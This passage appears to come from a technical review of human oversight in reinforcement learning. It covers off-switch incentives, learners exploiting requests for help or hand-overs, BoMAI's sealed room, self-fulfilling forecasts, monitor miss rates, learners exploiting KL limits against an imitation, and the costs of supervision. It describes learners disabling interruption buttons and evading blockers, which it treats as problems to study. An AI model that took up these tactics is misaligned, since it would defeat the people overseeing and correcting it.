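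Whether a learner resists interruption also depends on how designers record it. In an off-switch test by Leike and colleagues, the learner earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step. On the way, it has a 50% chance of being held in a corridor until the episode ends after 100 steps, unless it first presses a button that disables the interruption. Without the button, it averages less than −25. If designers record that the learner tried to walk on and failed to move, even Q-learning treats this as a fact about the corridor and learns to press the button. Recording instead that someone imposed the action "stay" gives Q-learning no incentive to press it.

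Orseau and Armstrong left open whether algorithms that search directly for a good policy could be safely interruptible, and the evolution strategies in Langlois and Everitt's experiments were not. Orseau and Armstrong also did not solve the problem of scheduled interruptions. A robot that someone switches off at 2 a.m. every night should put down its load beforehand, but a learner that ignores all interruptions will not prepare for one.

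Their definition covers only a single learner. If a person keeps stopping one of two delivery robots in a corridor, the other may learn to avoid the corridor because it treats the stopped robot as an obstacle.

### Requests for help

Asking the mentor to act is itself an action, and the learner may choose it for its results. Suppose a drone receives a reward of 5 for landing itself and 8 when its mentor lands it more gently. If the learner maximises reward and can ask without penalty, it will ask every time, even after it has learned to land. A penalty of 4 per request would stop this, but would also discourage requests that prevent damage the reward does not measure. The problem is worse if the mentor can do things the learner cannot, such as unlocking a hangar or approving a payment.

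A fixed rule for handing over control does not remove the learner's incentive to cause a hand-over. If the mentor takes over in unfamiliar states, the learner can give up 1 point of reward to fly into unfamiliar fog, let the mentor land, and earn 7 instead of 5. As before, whether it learns to do this depends on its algorithm. Evolution strategies would credit flying into fog with the reward from the mentor's landing, while Q-learning would count only the reward the learner's own best actions could earn there. So the designer has to keep reward from influencing either the rule that triggers a hand-over or the learner's plans for reaching one.

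*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) does this for a theoretical learner, BoMAI, by shortening its horizon. BoMAI works in episodes. As with Mentee, the probability of a hand-over depends on how much the learner expects to learn from its mentor, but the mentor then acts for a whole episode. When BoMAI acts for itself, it seeks only the current episode's reward, so a takeover in the next episode has no value to it.

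The short horizon also limits what BoMAI can gain from the people it talks to. BoMAI runs in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages and enters its rewards. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and the remaining steps give no reward, so BoMAI cannot get more reward by persuading the operator to do something outside the room.

Inside the room, BoMAI still has an incentive to give convincing answers, which will be correct only to the extent that the operator can tell correct answers from merely convincing ones. BoMAI might also wrongly believe that someone could change its stored rewards after the episode. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter prove that it will probably abandon such beliefs eventually if its prior sufficiently penalises models that use a lot of memory during an episode. The proof assumes that the mistaken models need more memory than the true one, and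 it offers no protection before BoMAI abandons them.

Plaut and colleagues' learner never uses rewards, so it has no incentive to seek favours from its mentor. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic learner does use them, and is more likely to ask its mentor for help when it expects the mentor to earn more reward. Its safety then depends on the mentor acting safely in whatever situation the learner has created.

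### Reports that change what they predict

If a learner repeatedly reports its predictions to people and trains on their reactions, those predictions can become self-fulfilling, even if the learner's only objective is accuracy.

Suppose a learner reports the probability p that a bank will fail. Customers who read the report withdraw money, so the true probability becomes 0.05 + 0.9p. Without any report, it is 5%. If the learner reports 5%, the true probability rises to 9.5%, which becomes the next report. If the learner keeps retraining on the latest results, its tenth report is 33%, its twentieth is 44%, and the reports approach 50%. A report of 50% is accurate, but it makes failure ten times as likely as it would be without any report.

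Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a model "performatively stable" if no other model would better fit the data that result from using it. They prove that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. For squared error in the bank example, the response must be less than 1. It is 0.9, so retraining converges.

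They distinguish this from a "performatively optimal" model, which has the smallest error once its effect on the data is taken into account. If the learner reports a 50% risk, the bank has a 50% chance of failing and the average squared error is 0.25. Reporting 100% would raise the chance of failure to 95% and cut the error to 0.05. Reporting 0% would lower the chance of failure to 5% and give the same error. A learner that chose its reports for accuracy, taking their effects into account, would therefore have no reason to prefer the bank's survival. Hibbard's learner chooses the model that best explains the past, so it would have no incentive to jump to 100%, but it could still drift towards 50%.

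Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle avoids both outcomes by scoring the learner only on reports that nobody reads. A random draw before each report gives it a chance of, say, 1% of being locked away. If it is locked away, the learner receives a score once the outcome is known. The learner's best strategy is therefore to report what would be true if nobody read the report, which for the bank is 5%.

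At that rate, the learner needs about 10,000 reports to obtain 100 scores, and people go without a forecast whenever the device locks one away. The forecast also estimates the risk if nobody reacts to it, rather than the risk once all the customers have read it. Earlier reports can still affect the scores, because customers who remember last week's warning may withdraw their money even though nobody has read this week's report. Designers would therefore have to score the learner on banks about which it has published nothing.

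## How much supervision does it take, and what risk remains?

Even a stand-in that the learner cannot influence has to be available when danger arises, and people can watch a machine for only a limited time. Designers can save human time by asking for help less often or by replacing people with programs, but each method introduces its own errors. Designers also have to measure the remaining risk, which can take longer than the training.

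### Hours of human time

A person watched the first four and a half hours of training in the Atari experiments of Saunders and colleagues, who break down such costs with a simple formula:

human time = time to judge one observation × observations per attempted catastrophe × catastrophes needed to train the blocker

In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 showed an attempted catastrophe, and the blocker needed 120 such examples. That makes about 16,000 seconds, or 4.4 hours, of supervision.

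The total was small because a beginner constantly makes mistakes. After 200,000 frames, the learner attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. If the person had started with a learner that careful, collecting 120 examples would have taken about 110 days without a break. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, a learner might have to play 100 million frames before it had seen every room with a ledge it could fall off. Saunders and colleagues estimate that watching all those frames would take a person at least a year.

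Surrogates also need many hours, because they have to take every action themselves. For the ReQueST experiment in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, 20 contractors recorded 15,000 short explorations of a small arena, working eight hours each. Feedback on what the system had learned took another ten hours. The task was only to collect apples without falling off the edge or touching certain blocks. The work was extremely monotonous, and a lag in the display gave some contractors mild motion sickness. Sharing the work this widely would be harder for a task like flying a helicopter, which few people can do safely.

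Robot operators can also spend many hours with little result. *Mulligan* (2026) tested HIL-SERL, a method in which an operator corrects the robot during training. It reports that operators spent 12 hours on one task, trying three ways of taking over from the start of training. None of the resulting policies succeeded in more than 8% of tests, while a run without an operator had reached 26% at a similar stage. Takeovers helped more once the policy could already succeed by itself.

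A robot may need fewer human takeovers as it improves. *ARMADA* (2025) describes a system that detects failures and requests human control. After two rounds of further training, its takeover rate fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 points for an earlier system, Sirius, although ARMADA needed more takeovers at first.

### What makes supervision expensive

Rare dangers require more supervision because the person has to watch everything that happens between them. If an attempted catastrophe occurred once in a million observations, collecting 120 examples at 0.8 seconds per observation would take about 26,700 hours, or 13 years of full-time work. A learner that improves faster can lengthen the supervision, because it soon stops making the mistakes needed to train the blocker. Saunders and colleagues suggest using a learner that seeks out catastrophes early on. This would shorten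 the supervision, but the person would have to catch every attempt.

Some machines also act too fast for a person to check each decision. The race car that Wendl and colleagues trained made 60 decisions a second, so it would make 48 in the 0.8 seconds the Pong supervisor took to judge one. Saunders and colleagues could slow their games down, but a real car has to be supervised in real time.

Supervisors may need to stay attentive throughout training, so a low takeover rate does not always mean little work. Liu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, point out that people make training safer but also limit its length and scale, because they tire, react late and cost money. If a person has to decide when to step in, they must watch all of training, and *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*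 (2025) counts every step as the expert's time. If the robot asks for help, the paper counts only the steps in which the expert is involved. This is fair when the expert can do something else in between. But if the robot needs help within a second, the expert must stay ready for a full hour of training, even if a takeover rate of 5% means they control the robot for only three minutes.

### Ways to save time, and the errors they add

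Once a blocker is trained, it can supervise later learners without more work from the person. But it can miss dangers that did not come up while the person was watching, such as the corner in Road Runner where the coyote could catch the bird. Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the person back whenever the learner's behaviour has changed, which brings back some of the work.

A learner can also ask the expert only about unfamiliar states. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2025) tested this on simulated robots that imitate an expert. For each state it visited, the learner measures the distance to the fifth-nearest state for which it already has the expert's answer. It asks only if that distance exceeds a threshold set once at the start. As answers accumulate, fewer states exceed the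 threshold, so the learner asks less often. When the researchers kept recalculating the threshold, the learner went on asking at nearly the same rate.

DAgger, the standard method for comparison, asks the expert about every state. The new rule needed 3.4% as many answers for balancing a double pendulum and 28% for pushing an object to a target. For a hopping robot it needed 37%, while an older rule needed 28%. The hopping expert usually fell after a few hops, so a state could be familiar because the expert had often failed there.

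These savings are measured in expert answers rather than hours of human work, because the experts were trained programs. The learner asks its questions only after an attempt has ended, which frees the expert from constant attention but leaves the learner unprotected during the attempt. For dangerous machines, the rule for when to ask would have to work in real time and recognise every new danger. The learner won't ask for help if a dangerous state looks familiar.

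*Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility* (2026) describes a system that calls an operator only when a digital twin, a simulated copy of the robot and its surroundings, detects a failure. The operator then demonstrates the task and doesn't have to watch the training. In one session, the operator made 230 attempts in 35 minutes, but only 10 met the standard for a complete demonstration. The system will miss any failure that the twin does not reproduce.

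One person can supervise several robots if they rarely need help at the same time. In *HELP* (2026), two people look after twelve robots. One walks the floor, resets robots and flags those in trouble, while the other takes control remotely when an alert arrives. Learning the remote operator's job can take weeks or months. Sharing an operator also means that a robot may have to wait for help, which is more dangerous for a car on a motorway than for a robot arm that can stop while it waits. If each of twelve robots independently needs the remote operator 5% of the time, two or more will need help at once about 12% of the time.

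AI supervisors can take over some of the corrections. *UniIntervene* (2026) used one on five tasks with a real robot arm and needed 57% fewer human interventions than HIL-SERL, while the average success rate rose. Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), trains the supervisor alongside the learner to decide when to step in, how to correct the robot and when to return control. A person can still override both programs. But if the AI supervisor misjudges a situation and does not step in, the person has to notice the problem without an alert, after long periods in which the program handled everything.

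### Replacing the mentor with an imitation

Designers could save even more time by training a program to imitate a trusted person and using the imitation instead. They can let the imitation act, or use it to limit another learner, which they train to collect reward but penalise for straying too far from what the imitation would do. Developers have trained language models in this second way, with a model of human writing as the imitation. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this limit can fail in new situations even if the person is completely trustworthy.

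The usual measure of straying is the KL divergence, the average over the learner's actions of

log(learner's probability of the action / imitation's probability of the action)

If the imitation gives an action a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the learner always takes it, the learner's divergence from the imitation is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the real person would never take that action, the learner's divergence from the person is infinite, but designers who have only the imitation can calculate only the 6.9 nats.

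A careful imitation must give some probability to actions the person would never take, because in a new situation no evidence rules them out. The theorem concerns an ideal imitation that considers every program that might have produced the person's behaviour. Like the environments in Ebtekar and Cohen's proof, some of these programs behave normally until an event happens for the first time. They then pursue the maximum reward, and the person's earlier record cannot rule them out. If the code for this switch adds 20 bits to a program, that program has about a millionth of the weight of its normal counterpart. Once the event happens, the learner can pursue reward while adding a total of about 20 × ln 2, or 14 nats, to its divergence from the imitation, however long it continues.

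More data about the person hardly helps. As data accumulates, some simple events happen for the first time, but others still have never happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has never happened grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. The penalty can therefore be loosened only extremely slowly as data accumulates if it is to keep constraining the learner.

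In the experiment, the imitation was Mixtral, an openly available language model. The learner played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral also played the student. Another program scored how positive the student's replies were, from 0 to 1, and the learner's reward depended on that score. The learner's total divergence from Mixtral could not exceed 10 or 20 nats per conversation, depending on the limit set.

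With a budget of 20 nats, the learner learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. The learner used most of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral assigned a high probability to further silence, so staying silent used very little more of the budget. Silences were no less frequent in longer conversations with the same budget.

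With a limit of 10 nats, the learner also gave many empty replies, though less consistently. That limit roughly allows behaviour that Mixtral would produce once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep failing to reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". Another language model compared the conversations and rated the original Mixtral's teaching above the 20-nat learner's 89% of the time.

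The experiment tests only part of the argument. A silent teacher is not a catastrophe, and silence is simple for different reasons than in the theory, where a policy of maximising reward is itself simple to describe. The theorem also describes an ideal predictor that no computer could run. Still, the experiment shows that a learner trained for reward can push an imitation into a simple pattern that people would rarely follow. An imitation that acts by itself is less likely to fall into such a pattern, because these patterns seldom appear unless training searches for them.

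Cohen and colleagues propose an imitation of a person that can ask that person for help. It keeps several plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. If three models give an action 30%, 20% and 0%, the imitation gives it 0%. The leftover probability is the chance that it asks for help. If one of the models is correct, the imitation never makes an action more likely than the person would, so a limit based on it is at least as strict as one based on the person. But the calculation is intractable, and they could not test it. Where catastrophes are possible, they are also reluctant to recommend substituting a handful of trained models without a strong argument that these cover all the important possibilities.

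### How many safe trials are enough?

Designers need to know how often their chosen method still fails. If each trial has a probability p of ending in catastrophe, n independent trials will all be safe with probability (1 − p)^n. For p = 3/n, this is about e^(−3), or 5%. So if n trials produce no catastrophe, designers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n.

| Rate to rule out | Trials without a catastrophe | Time at four seconds per trial |
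|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3.3 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 3,300 hours |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 380 years |

One catastrophe would raise the second figure from 3 million trials to about 4.7 million. Robot experiments are usually far smaller. *UniIntervene* measured final success in 20 attempts per task, and a robot that succeeded in all 20 could still fail about 14% of the time.

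The calculation assumes that the trials match the conditions of use and that the learner doesn't change. If it keeps training, the earlier trials tested a policy it no longer follows. Testing can also cause the harm it is meant to rule out. If the true rate were 1 catastrophe in 100,000 trials, three million real trials would cause about 30.

A supervisor makes testing safer and, under one assumption, much quicker. Suppose the learner attempts nothing dangerous in 30,000 trials, and the supervisor catches all 300 dangerous actions staged by the designers. The learner's rate of dangerous attempts is then probably below 1 in 10,000, and the supervisor's miss rate below 1 in 100. Multiplying these rates gives a risk below one in a million after 33 hours of trials, plus the staged tests. The calculation assumes that the supervisor is just as likely to catch the learner's own dangerous actions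 as the staged ones. This assumption failed in Road Runner, because training had favoured the actions that the blocker missed.

### Missed dangers and poor corrections

A supervisor who misses 1% of dangerous actions will let through ten of every thousand. For a 99% chance of stopping all thousand, the supervisor could miss no more than about one in 100,000. Reducing the number of attempts may be easier than making the supervisor that reliable. The supervised Pong learner tried a forbidden move about once in 80 games, so a supervisor who missed 1% would have let one through about every 8,000 games. But the supervisor may miss a larger share of attempts as they become rarer, because a person who has seen nothing happen for weeks is less likely to be paying attention.

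A person who does step in may choose a poor correction. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with operating robots supervised training on three simulated tasks. They tended to intervene when the robot stopped making progress, but their action was better than the robot's own in only 52–70% of corrections. These tasks measured progress, not danger, and recognising that a robot arm should stop may be easier than knowing how it should grip an object. But a learner that treats every correction as right will also learn from the bad ones.

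### Risks that more watching may not remove

Stand-ins can do harm themselves. In the ReQueST experiment, every unsafe event during training was a contractor's mistake. The researchers had not tried very hard to prevent these mistakes and thought that incentives to be careful would reduce them. A version trained without the unsafe recordings was about as safe in the final tests, so the accidents taught the learner little that it could not learn from safe recordings and feedback.

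People cannot block dangers they do not recognise. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* warns that future systems might interfere with their own rewards in ways nobody notices. Some ordinary dangers also give no warning. A robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor does no damage until it lets go. It could practise with plastic cups, provided it then applied what it learned to porcelain.

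Slow harms are hard to catch because no single action looks wrong. A crop-spraying drone may add a harmless trace of pesticide to a stream on each flight, yet kill the fish after 500 flights. A supervisor who judges each flight separately would approve them all, and a blocker trained on those decisions would too. Someone would have to measure the pesticide in the stream and limit the total.

Training can also miss rare situations. If a dangerous gust occurs on one flight in 10,000, 3,000 test flights have a 74% chance of not including one. A fleet that later makes a million flights will encounter about 100 of them. Cohen and colleagues note that developers of self-driving cars keep encountering new road conditions despite their enormous datasets. Staging strong winds in a wind tunnel or simulation might help, but watching the same test flights more closely would not.

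### Parenting

Someone eventually has to decide when the learner may act alone. Frye and Feige (2019) tried to make this hand-over gradual in *PARENTING*. Their learner asks a "parent" for guidance in unfamiliar places and receives feedback on longer stretches of its behaviour as it improves.

Before each step, the learner counts how many times it has asked for guidance in similar immediate surroundings. If the count is f, it asks with probability p^f, so it always asks the first time. With p = 0.5, the probability falls to 12.5% after three questions, while with p = 0.99 it is still 97%. When it asks, the learner proposes two actions, and the parent chooses one or rejects both, in which case the learner proposes another pair. Training directly makes the preferred actions more likely, so the learner doesn't have to try dangerous actions to find out what reward they bring.

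Frye and Feige tested this in a small grid world where the learner could fall into water and drown. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it drowned about 2,300 times before it learned the best route. With p = 0.5, it drowned 15 times on average and asked for guidance 25 times. With p = 0.99, it drowned 0.6 times on average and asked 49 times.

A learner that only followed the parent's choices would not become much better than the parent. In familiar places, the learner therefore records clips of its own behaviour and asks the parent to compare them. The clips start at one step and grow longer as the learner improves. Longer clips can help the parent judge, just as a weak chess player may miss the point of a move but recognise its value after seeing what follows. In a plant-watering task, the parent's own strategy watered about two plants per attempt. After four stages of 1,000 questions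 each, the learner scored close to an ordinary reinforcement learner, which watered more than five.

Frye and Feige also trained the learner only while a supervisor was present, then removed the supervisor. The learner never took the forbidden shortcut in 100 trials, which rules out rates above about 3%. But in four trials it ran into a wall because the world looked different without the supervisor.

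The "parent" in these experiments was a program that never made a mistake. The learner judged familiarity from the four squares around it, so it could miss a danger further away. The parent also reviewed clips only after the learner had acted. That delay is harmless in a grid world, but longer clips give a real machine more time to do something irreversible before anyone reviews it.

*Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Goecks, 2020) also reduces human involvement in stages. People first demonstrate a task, then intervene while the learner tries it, and finally leave the learner to improve through reinforcement learning. Goecks tested the approach on simulated drones and standard control tasks.

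### The hand-over

A learner can succeed under supervision without being ready to work alone. In another of *Mulligan*'s runs, the operator spent 7.9 hours on training and controlled the robot in 44.9% of frames. Late in the run, the operator took over in 85–96% of attempts. The success rate with this help rose to 95%, but the policy's final success rate on its own was 2%.

A learner may need to struggle before it can recover by itself. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) recommends that when a robot has gone badly off course but is within safe boundaries, the operator leave it alone until time runs out. After five such failures in a row, the operator demonstrates the whole task. The operators found these instructions impractical to follow strictly. The advice also depends on the boundaries, because without them the robot would practise recovering in situations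 where a supervisor should intervene.

Switching control between the robot and the operator can also cause errors. *ROVE* (2026) cites research on robot hands in which a mismatch between the robot's position and the operator's controls caused sudden jumps and worse behaviour afterwards. In *Mulligan*, a fault in the hand controller carried the gripper setting over from one takeover to the next, so the operator's first action could include an old gripper command, which the learner would then have recorded as a human correction.

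A falling takeover rate can also mislead designers, because it may mean that the supervisor has grown tired or come to trust the learner too much, not that the learner has improved. Designers could test the supervisor's attention by staging dangers that an attentive supervisor would catch. They could then stop training and keep the supervisor in place while they count how often the learner attempts something dangerous. If they later resume training, they have to restart the count.
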